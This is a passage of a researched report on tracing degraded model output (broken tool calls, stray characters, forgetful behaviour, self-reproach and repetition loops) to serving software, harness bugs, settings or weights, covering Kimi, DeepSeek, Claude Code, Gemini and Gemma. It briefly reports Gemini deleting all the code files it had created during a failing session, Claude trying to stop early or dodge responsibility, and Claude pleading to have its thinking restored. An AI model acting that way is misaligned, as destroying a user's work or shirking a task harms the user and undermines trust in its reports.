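On Groq, the model's calls were all valid, but it called tools too rarely or at the wrong times. On Nebius, it made about half as many calls as on Moonshot's own API, and one in six was invalid. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version that Moonshot tested on the same day, called tools too often on Chutes, making a tool call in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's API.

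vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such gaps can arise. Its author ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API in an earlier test. To find the cause, the author applied the chat template in a separate program and sent the finished prompt directly to the engine. Most of the failures disappeared, although the weights and the engine were the same. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model was continuing the conversation as plain text when it should have been answering.

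Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template copied the list's programming notation into the prompt. vLLM also threw away usable tool calls if their labels were slightly wrong, such as "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". The model tended to produce such labels when the conversation history contained them. Moonshot's API avoids this by correcting the labels in the history before passing it to the model.

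After the template was repaired, 1,007 of vLLM's 1,325 tool calls were valid. Many of the other 318 requested tools that were not available in that conversation, which the author attributes to the model itself. vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, a component of Moonshot's API that prevents such calls by allowing the model to generate only tokens that fit the available tools.

Six entries in Moonshot's full results, including vLLM and Together, scored between 72% and 76%. Six separate bugs would be unlikely to produce such similar scores, so these servers probably lacked an Enforcer. If so, the invalid calls came from the weights, and the official server's output masked a weakness in the model. A worse result on one host therefore doesn't prove that the host is faulty.

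In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader version of the test, Moonshot AI reports that wrong sampling settings also caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company's own API now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. The new test first checks that a host enforces such settings. It also includes long mathematics problems, because short questions can miss KV cache bugs and the effects of coarse rounding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

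The differences are much smaller for a newer model, Kimi K3. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eleven hosts with accuracy between 95% and 101% of a reference server's. The score combines tests of tool use, difficult questions and long texts. Two hosts scored 101%, which suggests differences of a point or so are chance. None of the eleven shows a failure on the scale of Kimi K2's, but the model and the tests differ from those of 2025, so the figures don't prove that hosts have improved.

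Wang (2026), in *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents*, also found no reliable difference in quality. Wang had an agent recreate 20 web pages from screenshots, three times with each host. About 96% of tool calls succeeded on both. Wang cautions that two hosts listing the same model may not run the same revision of the weights or the same numerical precision. People comparing commercial hosts usually have to trust that these match, whereas someone who downloads the files can check them.

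### The character that followed DeepSeek V3.1

DeepSeek V3.1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a fault that did not depend on which server ran it. Soon after its release in August 2025, users reported that the Chinese character 极 ("extreme") was appearing in unrelated text and code, reportedly on several independent hosts. *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, says that when the model added functions to an existing file, it often inserted the character into the file's path, making the path wrong.

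The symptom resembles the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, which Anthropic traced to a wrong configuration on some of its servers, but that fault produced characters from more than one script. A serving bug could insert the same character on independent hosts only if they all had the bug. They might, since many hosts use vLLM or SGLang, and the files for GLM-4.7-Flash show how a shared setting can look like a fault in the weights. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison that sent the same prompts to several hosts of DeepSeek V3.1 and counted the stray characters.

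DeepSeek's response is better evidence. On 22 September 2025 the company released new weights, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. In its English announcement, DeepSeek (2025) promised "no more random chars" and fewer mix-ups between Chinese and English. It was more cautious on the model's Hugging Face page, where it wrote only of "reducing" occasional abnormal characters, and in its Chinese announcement, where it said the update eased the problem. If the company's servers had been at fault, it could have repaired them without releasing new weights.

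This makes the weights the most likely cause, though DeepSeek did not explain where the character came from or publish its frequency before and after the update. The company moved its own app and API to Terminus at the same time, and could also have changed its serving software. The Cursor user who wrote that Terminus fixed the bug was still waiting for Cursor to offer it, so they may have been relying on the announcement.

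A fault in the weights can still show up more often on one host than another, because hosts use different sampling settings. Suppose that at some point in a file path the weights give the correct token a probability of 0.97 and 极 a probability of 0.025. A host with a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the correct token, so its users never see 极 there. A host with a top-p of 0.99 keeps both, so 极 appears about once in 40 attempts. Users would probably blame the second host, although both hosts are running the same flawed weights correctly.

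## Claude Code's lost reasoning history in spring 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic, had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and two related products. The company found that its API and the inference layer behind it were unaffected.

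| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the second was a programming error. Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but users found the difference larger. The length limit allowed Claude 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in a final answer. It passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

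Nolan reports that Anthropic first implied users were largely to blame, and that many customers suspected the company of saving scarce computing power. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the lower default effort in mid-April but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

### A single clearing that never stopped

Claude Code normally sends Claude's written reasoning back with the rest of the conversation, so the prompt for each new turn includes the reasons for earlier edits. This extra text adds the most processing when a user returns after a long break, because Anthropic keeps the cached prompt only for a limited time and its servers must then process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude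 Code team. If a user left a session of 900,000 tokens for an hour, the next message would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make that message cheaper by having Claude Code instruct the API to leave out the old reasoning after an hour of inactivity. The cached copy was gone by then anyway, so a shorter prompt meant less to process. Claude Code should have done this once and then gone back to sending the full reasoning history. Instead, it repeated the instruction in every request until the user closed the program.

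The instruction, `clear_thinking_20251015`, has a setting for how many turns of reasoning to keep, and Claude Code set it to 1. Anthropic's documentation, *Context editing*, defines a turn as starting with a user's message and including all the tool calls that follow. While Claude worked alone, the prompt still contained its reasoning for the current turn. The user's next message started a new turn and removed that reasoning, even if Claude was in the middle of a task, so a programmer who stepped in to correct Claude made the problem worse.

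Suppose Claude opens a settings file, works out that the settings are correct and the fault is in a function elsewhere, and begins to change that function. The programmer then asks for a small addition. The next prompt contains the settings file and the half-finished edit, but not the reasoning that led from one to the other. Claude may check the file again, or mistake the edit for an error and undo it. Either would be a sensible response to that prompt, but would look confused to the programmer, who remembers the last ten minutes.

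The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Removing reasoning from a prompt invalidates the cached copy from that point on, so the servers had to reprocess the rest of the prompt. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The API removed the reasoning as the request specified, and the server computed correct probabilities for the shortened prompt. The removed text never reached the model, whereas in the GLM-5 case a damaged cache could cut the model off from text that had arrived intact. Claude repeated steps in its work, but its replies were fluent, with no garbled text or looping phrases.

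An engineer who ruled out the server could easily have blamed the weights by mistake. If the engineer had saved a faulty request and run it on a reference implementation, the same forgetful behaviour would probably have appeared, because the prompt would still have been incomplete. The match would show that the server was sound, but not whether the model or the harness was at fault. To find out, the engineer would have to restore the missing reasoning and run the request again.

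### What models lose with their reasoning

Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much worse Claude performs without its earlier reasoning, and other models differ enormously. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, gave eight open models tasks that required several turns of tool calls. For each model they kept the weights, engine and settings the same and deleted only the reasoning from earlier turns, leaving the actions and their results in place. These are five of the eight:

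| Model | Tasks solved, full history | Tasks solved, reasoning deleted | Sessions with a repeated call, full history | Sessions with a repeated call, reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 16.8% | 22.7% |

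Deleting the reasoning left Baichuan almost unable to do the tasks but made no difference to Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size. It also didn't reliably cause repetition. GLM-Z1-9B repeated itself less without its reasoning, because it tended to give up.

The clearest repetition appeared when the researchers deleted the reasoning from only the first 40% of the turns. R1-Distill-14B then made an identical call at least twice in 66.4% of its sessions, and in one session it listed the same directory 418 times. Qwen3-8B showed a milder problem on one task, which it completed in six calls with its reasoning and in 410 without it. Such repeated work is consistent with Anthropic's current help page for developers, *Preserved thinking*, which warns that dropping earlier reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens a model writes.

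Qwen3 models may cope well without earlier reasoning because their chat template discards it by default, but the evidence conflicts even for them. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's benchmark results by roughly 3% to 5%. Li and colleagues, who took their tasks from the same benchmark, found no clear difference for that model.

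Reasoning afresh on each turn can make up for much of the loss. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had models archive files without touching locked ones, while background events kept changing the locks. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason at all, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each command, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in episodes of up to sixteen turns, twice the usual length, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped when the model did not reason before the current command.

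Both exceptions are relevant to Claude Code, where a session can run to hundreds of tool calls. From 26 March to 7 April, the clearing bug overlapped with the lower default effort, so many users had a model that reasoned less on each turn and, if they had taken a break, had also lost its earlier reasoning. The two changes may have done more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, though nobody has tested this on Claude.

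Other harnesses have lost reasoning in the same way. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, complained that many applications failed to send its M2 model's earlier reasoning back (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company reported that M2 scored 87 with that reasoning and 64 without it on Tau², a test of conversations that involve tools (MiniMax, 2025). The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming repairs, where M2 scored 69.4 with the reasoning and 67.2 without it.

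### Why reviews, tests and staff missed the bug

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. One reason is that the bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and automated tests rarely wait that long. Such sessions were normal for some users, though Anthropic called them a corner case. When the postmortem came out, Willison (2026) had eleven open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

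Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, on message queueing, ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The overlapping changes made the complaints hard to interpret, as in 2025. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, three weeks before the clearing bug existed, so the earliest complaints must have had other causes.

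Engineers later gave the faulty code to an automatic reviewer based on Opus 4.7, which found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. Anthropic has promised to give its reviewing tool this wider access and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It also plans to release risky changes gradually and to test every system prompt change on each model.

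A test could now check for this bug more directly, because the API's responses include the number of turns whose reasoning it has cleared. The test would simulate an idle hour, send two more messages and confirm that the API clears nothing on the second. On newer models, the API also returns an error when a harness alters the text before a block of reasoning, but this would not stop a repeat of the bug, because deletions that the API makes at the harness's request are exempt.

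### Laurenzo's audit

Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted a long complaint on GitHub with data from 6,852 Claude Code session files. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the analysis to Ben Vanik, who published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The logs contained 234,760 tool calls from his work on compilers and drivers between 30 January and 1 April.

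The audit's most useful measure is how many files Claude read for each edit it made. It fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 in mid-March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", went from 8.2 to 21 per thousand tool calls, and Vanik interrupted Claude more than six times as often. InfoQ concluded that these symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The dates fit less well:

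| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Clearing bug introduced |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

About two-thirds of the decline came before the first of the three changes. The postmortem supports the audit's claim that Claude reasoned less from early March, and the lower effort may explain some of the further decline. The data cover only the first week of the clearing bug, when the ratio hardly changed, and end before the length limit. Vanik's logs show Claude Code hiding its reasoning in nearly every session from 10 March. If this was the display change that suppressed the clearing bug, the bug did not affect most of his command-line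 sessions.

The audit noted that quality fell as the reasoning disappeared from the logs, and suggested instead that Anthropic was rationing reasoning. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the setting in question only hid the reasoning from the user and did not shorten it. He offered two explanations for the shorter reasoning that the audit had estimated: the lower default effort, and adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning. Adaptive thinking had become the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which fits the start of the decline much better, but the postmortem does not mention it. The earliest sessions may also predate Opus 4.6 and so have used a model with different weights.

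Some of the audit's most quoted figures are weak. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik wrote it in response to that behaviour, so it probably never fired earlier only because it didn't exist. The audit also reports an 80-fold rise in API requests between February and March. Its February total is 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and since every prompt needs at least one request, the February logs must be incomplete. Vanik had also begun to run many more sessions at once, which would itself increase requests.

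Claude wrote the audit's text and ended it with a plea to have its ability to think restored. The plea is no better evidence than Grok's explanation of its own glitch, because Claude had the logs but no information about Anthropic's settings. The counts of files read and edited do not depend on Claude's opinion of itself, and they show a real change in how it worked for one demanding user.

Part of that change may have come from the model. In another exchange, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose requests all specified high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking gave too little reasoning to some turns and said his team was investigating with the model team. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off in the meantime. One user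 reported a huge improvement, but the user who supplied the transcripts still got poor answers.

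## Gemini's loops of self-reproach

In July 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor left Google's Gemini to build a compiler. Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug, called itself a fool, and eventually wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* goes through Gemini's log in order.

Other users had seen similar replies. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) describes a screenshot from June in which Gemini wrote that it could "no longer be trusted" and then deleted all the code files it had created. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes what looks like the same exchange, in which Gemini advised the user to find "a more competent assistant". According to Android Authority, another user was merging some old files when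 Gemini called itself useless and an idiot.

On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, replied to one of these posts on X that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix". A Google DeepMind spokesperson then told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had released updates addressing it since the compiler log appeared. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* reproduces that statement. Google does not seem to have published a technical cause.

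The 1% figure is an upper limit, and the true rate was probably far lower. If each request had independently had a 1% chance of looping, a coding session of 100 requests would have had a 63% chance of at least one loop, and complaints would have been widespread.

### What "bug" could mean

Companies use the word "bug" for almost any behaviour they intend to fix. Kilpatrick could have meant a serving fault, like the damaged caches that Z.ai linked to repetition in GLM-5. He could also have meant decoding settings, such as a temperature or repetition penalty that lets a loop continue even though the code works as designed. A third possibility is a tendency in the weights, which is the most likely source of the stray character in DeepSeek V3.1. The statement that Google had "shipped updates" fits all three, because a company can update its servers, default settings or weights.

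A serving fault doesn't depend on what the text means, so it is a poor explanation for self-reproach. It might corrupt tokens or cut the model off from part of its context, but it would not repeatedly produce the same theme in unrelated tasks. The link between the loops and failing tasks is weaker evidence against a serving fault than it seems, because failing tasks run longer than successful ones and so give a rare fault more chances to occur.

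Decoding settings act on the scores the model produces, so they can make self-reproach more or less common only if the weights already give it a reasonable probability.

### From cautious optimism to 86 repetitions

Gemini's tone was calm at the start of the log. After a large rewrite of the code, it wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic that this will be the one". Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro. It announced a "moment of truth", declared itself defeated, and then made more than 20 further attempts, during which it called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". Even late in the session, its outbursts contained specific diagnoses. In one, it noted that "the operands are backwards" after predicting a stroke and before promising to be very careful.

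All of this is grammatical, and the language gets stronger as the failures accumulate. A damaged cache or a wrong token would not produce text that fits the situation so well. The weights are the most natural explanation for this part of the log, since the text is a plausible continuation of a long record of failed tests. A serving fault could still have contributed earlier by making Gemini's code worse, as the vLLM fault did with Gemma 3's arithmetic. In that case, the server would have caused the test failures, but the despairing text that followed would still have come from the weights.

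The final report shows the output turning into a loop. Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe, then to all possible and impossible universes, and finally to everything and nothing. Each statement began with the same words and changed only the ending. Gemini then dropped the endings and repeated only "I am a disgrace."

Repetition makes further repetition more likely, so the loop needed no new fault to start. The sentence is about five tokens long, so 86 repetitions take about 430 tokens. If the chance of breaking out is about 1 in 620 at each token, a loop has an even chance of lasting that long. That rate is within the range Chen and Wang measured in open models. A correctly served model can therefore produce such a run, although this doesn't prove that Gemini was correctly served.

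### Gemma under repeated rejection

The best evidence for a cause in the weights comes from Gemma, Google's family of open models, which researchers can run without Google's servers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a series of tasks and rejected every answer. Some tasks were impossible. In one, the model had to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. After each attempt, it received a reply such as "No, that's not right. Try again."

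The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model at a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as high frustration. GPT-5-mini rated a sample of 260 replies again, and 78% of its ratings were within a point of Claude's. The ratings measure only language, and the researchers leave open whether anything like an emotion produces it.

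Gemma 3 27B showed high frustration in 35% of its replies on average, and in over 70% of eight-turn conversations. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families stayed below 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiraled into self-criticism. In one reply, it offered its "most sincere apologies" for an "astounding inability to solve this puzzle".

Soligo and colleagues then changed one feature of the conversations at a time:

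| Change to the puzzle conversations | High-frustration replies from Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| None | About 80% by the fifth turn |
| The model's own earlier replies removed | About 14% by the fifth turn |
| "Continue" or "Okay" in place of each rejection | Almost none |
| Whole history pasted into a single message | 77% by the eighth turn |

The wording of the user's messages made the difference, since frustration stayed flat in the conversations with "Okay", which had just as many turns. Both vLLM and SGLang have had bugs in their handling of Gemma 3, and a bug that affected long texts could make replies worse with every turn, but it should have done so in the "Okay" conversations too.

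Another experiment traced the behaviour to post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which simply continues text, into an assistant. The researchers took the openings of some of Gemma's frustrated answers, cut them off while the text was still neutral, paraphrased them to remove Gemma's style, and had several models continue them. High frustration appeared in 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations, 2% of its base model's, and none of those from the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models of all three families had similar tendencies, which post-training reduced in Qwen and OLMo and increased in Gemma. PC Gamer suggested that Gemini had picked up its despair from programmers' writing on the internet, which may be where the language comes from but doesn't explain this difference between the families.

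The researchers could also remove most of the behaviour by changing the weights with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles cut Gemma's rate of high frustration from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions unrelated to puzzles. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all 62, while training only the layers from 40 onwards did little. The tendency therefore arises well before the model computes its logits and the sampler picks a token.

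Retraining helped much less once a spiral had begun. When the researchers gave the retrained model an extremely frustrated reply to finish, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, and no model in this test recovered reliably. Dhoot and Shah found in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* that Gemma 4, Google's next generation, became only slightly more frustrated than other companies' models. It also seems to recover better than Gemma 3. When they rewrote six of its earlier turns to sound frustrated, its next replies were much calmer, whereas Gemma 3 carried on in the same tone. They could not explain the change.

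No one outside Google knows what in Gemma 3's post-training caused the problem. A reader asked what Google was doing differently in a comment on *Gemma Needs Help*, a forum post that summarises the study, and was told that this is hard to establish without access to the training details. Another reader wondered whether models trained very hard to please users might react badly when they cannot do so.

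In the compiler session, unlike in these experiments, the user was absent and could not reject anything. Failed tests may have had the same effect as rejections, since each attempt presumably produced an error report. Cursor would have sent Gemini's own earlier outbursts back to it along with these reports, and the table suggests that this matters a great deal. A harness that removed the self-reproach from the history might have stopped the escalation without any change to the model.

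Gemma remains indirect evidence about Gemini, because the two families have different weights and similar behaviour can have different causes. Soligo and colleagues could reach Gemini only through an API, so they could not retrain it, examine its base model or run it on other software. They did show that the behaviour also appears in Gemma when someone other than Google runs the weights, which a fault confined to Google's servers can't explain.

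Their transcripts also show that broken grammar, which pointed to a serving fault in the Grok case, can come from the weights at the end of a long spiral. Gemma's most extreme replies became incoherent, as in "I AM FORGET NEVER. what am trying do doing!" The researchers ran Gemma themselves, and the collapse came after many turns of escalating text. Grok's word salad is harder to explain this way, since a one-word prompt was enough to produce it.

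### Models that swear when stuck

Models from companies other than Google also have outbursts when they fail. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, searched the reasoning and messages of 102 models over 200,353 task attempts and found swear words in 14 of the models (*Who Else Gives a F*ck?*, 2026). Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most, in 8.2% of its attempts, often just after a check had failed. Excluding Inkling 2 Small, models wrote "fuck" in 33 graded benchmark attempts, 29 of which failed.

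Vals AI's earlier report, *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), covers the Thinking Machines model of that name. On a task about a crack in silicon, the model worked out that its own cleanup command had been stopping its jobs, and wrote "I KILLED IT MYSELF". The outburst was about the actual problem, as with Gemini's operands.

Comparisons between related models again suggest that training matters. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, never swore. Kimi K3 swore in 0.5% of its attempts, while Ember-1, which Fireworks made by training Kimi K3 further to reason more briefly, swore in 1.8%. The servers may also have differed, so these comparisons isolate the effect of training less well than the ones with Gemma. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), Connor Frank, who wrote both reports, suspects that companies now train models on harder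 tasks, where the models reach more dead ends.

TechSpot also reports that attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% overall. But about 75% of Inkling 2 Small's graded attempts failed, and 96% of those failures contained no swearing, so swearing is a poor way to detect failure. It also appeared mostly in very long attempts, which may have been harder to begin with.

Every model that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026, a year after the Gemini incident. The search covered only a short list of swear words, so it would have missed any earlier model that berated itself without swearing, for example by writing "I am a disgrace".

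One of Inkling 2 Small's attempts closely resembles the compiler log. While trying to work out an asteroid's orbit, the model wrote one reply of more than 500,000 characters that cycled through the same few sentences and used some form of "fuck" 158 times. It kept looping for another 37 steps, until the context window was full. Vals AI had used Thinking Machines' own API, so here too the weights are a better explanation for the swearing than for the length of the loop.

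### What could have prolonged the loop

Kilpatrick's phrase "infinite looping bug" fits the end of the compiler log much better than the beginning, and a setting or a fault may have helped to keep the loop going. Temperature could greatly affect how likely a loop is to continue. Suppose the model gives each successive token of the loop a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the chance of 430 such tokens in a row is about 1 in 6,000. At 0.5, each token's probability rises to 0.9996, and the chance of the whole run rises to 84%. The temperature used in the compiler session is not public.

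Google's later advice shows that this concern is realistic. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The *Troubleshooting guide* suggests workarounds for repeated tokens. Neither guide discusses the 2025 incident, but both treat repetition as something developers can influence through their requests.

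Later Gemini models also had loops that contained no self-reproach. In the Google developer forum report *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user describes loops in 3% to 5% of answers about logic or code. The model checked one number after another, such as 67,108,863 and then 67,108,864, until it reached the length limit, instead of deriving a general formula. Gemini 3 Pro got stuck on a phrase in Cursor, the editor from the compiler incident. A reply in the forum thread *Gemini 3 "I should always be" derailment* describes this as an extreme case of a known issue, at around 300,000 tokens of context. The technology site Nokiapoweruser reports that Google has since fixed repeated text in Gemini 3.5 Flash.

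Google had noticed a related behavior before the compiler log appeared, in an agent playing a Pokémon game. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls this observation anecdotal. A long debugging session would create the same conditions, and the actions the model could repeat would include apologies.

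These loops suggest that Gemini's repetition and self-reproach were separate problems that happened to occur together in the compiler session. Both appear again in one reply from Soligo and colleagues' study. After several rejections, Gemini 2.5 Pro firmly explained that it could not write a program, then began a sentence with "This is a final" and continued with "a a a a an a an a". The refusal is coherent, but the repetition at the end could have come from the model's weights, a bad setting or a server fault.

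A cache fault like those in GLM-5's serving software could also have contributed to the 86 repetitions. But no published evidence points to such a fault at Google, and the log as PC Gamer describes it contains no stray characters or unrelated words. The model's weights alone could have produced the whole log. If anything else contributed, a low temperature is the most plausible candidate.

Schmalbach reports in a post that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests containing sampling settings but ignore those settings, so a developer who gets a loop from either model can't rerun the prompt at another temperature to see whether the loop stops.

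## How often the serving software is to blame

Nobody appears to have published the share of apparent breakdowns that serving software causes. Measuring it would require tracing a random sample of bad replies from real traffic to their causes, and only the companies that serve the models have the logs. Well-known cases such as ChatGPT's word salad and Gemini's 86 repetitions can't replace such a sample, because they became well known for being unusual. Researchers have instead studied narrower questions by counting bug reports and service incidents.

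### Bugs in inference engines

Liu and colleagues took their 929 bugs from the public code repositories of five engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. By 1 December 2024, the repositories held 2,488 closed reports labelled as bugs. They drew a random sample for each engine, discarded feature requests, users' own mistakes and reports with too little information, and classified the rest by symptom and cause.

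About 65% of the bugs crashed the program, and 13% produced unexpected output. In 102 cases the generated text itself was wrong:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Different text with all randomness switched off | 17 |
| Abnormal length, including replies that never stopped | 15 |
| Repetition | 13 |

Garbled, meaningless and repetitive text together account for 70 bugs, or 7.5% of the total. The sample overweights smaller projects, since vLLM had 48% of the reports but only 31% of the sampled bugs. This probably matters little, because the mix of symptoms was very similar in all five engines.

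Of the 145 causes that Liu and colleagues assigned to unexpected output, 88 were errors in the engine's own calculations and logic, and only three concerned resources such as memory and the KV cache. Cache faults may be more common in commercial services. GLM-5's cache faults appeared only under heavy load, which someone running llama.cpp at home doesn't produce.

Gu and colleagues searched vLLM and SGLang reports for silent errors only, found 90, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was accuracy regression, meaning fluent text that scores worse on benchmarks. Nonsense, gibberish and loops, grouped as one category, made up 24.7%. Inconsistent results for the same input made up 23.6%, and the remaining 7.9% included broken tool calls.

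These percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 89 symptom labels but not out of 70 errors, so some errors probably had more than one label. If so, 22 of the 70 errors, or 31%, involved nonsense or loops.

Among the causes, logic errors in the serving framework accounted for 30.6%, model implementation for 25.5%, kernels for 24.5% and numerical precision for 19.4%. "Model implementation" means the engine's code and settings for running a particular model, not the model's weights. An example is vLLM's incorrect sliding window for Gemma 3.

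Degenerate output makes up about 69% of the wrong-text bugs in the five engines but only a quarter of the symptoms in the silent errors. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers collected and sorted the reports. Liu and colleagues had no category for a fall in benchmark scores, whereas Gu and colleagues used "accuracy" as a search term, along with words such as "garbage" and "inconsistent". The users may also differ, since a company that deploys vLLM is more likely to run benchmarks than someone who runs a model on a laptop and reads its replies.

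Both groups began with bugs in engines, so neither could have found that the weights were to blame for anything.

### Failures of open models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, came closer to the question by searching the repositories of the model developers themselves, where a user who thinks a model is broken might complain. From 5,302 reports about DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, all from before 23 April 2025, they confirmed 705 failures. Of these, 94 involved nonsensical or garbled text and 46 involved repetition, so about one failure in five was degenerate output. They sorted all 239 cases of incorrect behaviour, which include these 140, by cause:

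| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Incompatible software or library versions | 67 |
| Wrong settings | 63 |
| Tokenizer and text processing | 41 |
| Rounding to fewer bits and other numerical problems | 35 |
| Core algorithms, such as sampling | 22 |
| Other | 11 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that users struggle mainly with deployment and configuration, not with flaws in the models. This is convincing for crashes, which made up most of the 705 failures, but less so for bad output, because their scheme has no category for what a model learned in training. The nearest categories cover damaged files and faulty code. Yet they assigned a cause to all 239 bad-output cases, while leaving 20 crashes and hangs unexplained. They must therefore have put any loop that came from the weights under another heading, perhaps "wrong settings", since a higher temperature or a repetition penalty can sometimes stop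 it.

The search may also have missed some loops. Its terms included "error", "crash" and "problem" but not "repeat" or "loop", so a report saying only that the model kept repeating itself might not appear in the data.

Repetition accounts for 33% of the degenerate output in the users' reports (46 of 140) and 19% in the engine bugs (13 of 70). The difference would make sense if the model's weights caused some of the loops, since those would never become engine bugs. Badly chosen settings would have the same effect, and 13 bugs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

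These figures are all shares of reported problems. The researchers could not count successful requests or unreported failures. Each bug also counts once regardless of the damage it does, so a fault on one old graphics card counts as much as a fault that corrupts replies for every customer of a large provider.

### Incidents at Microsoft

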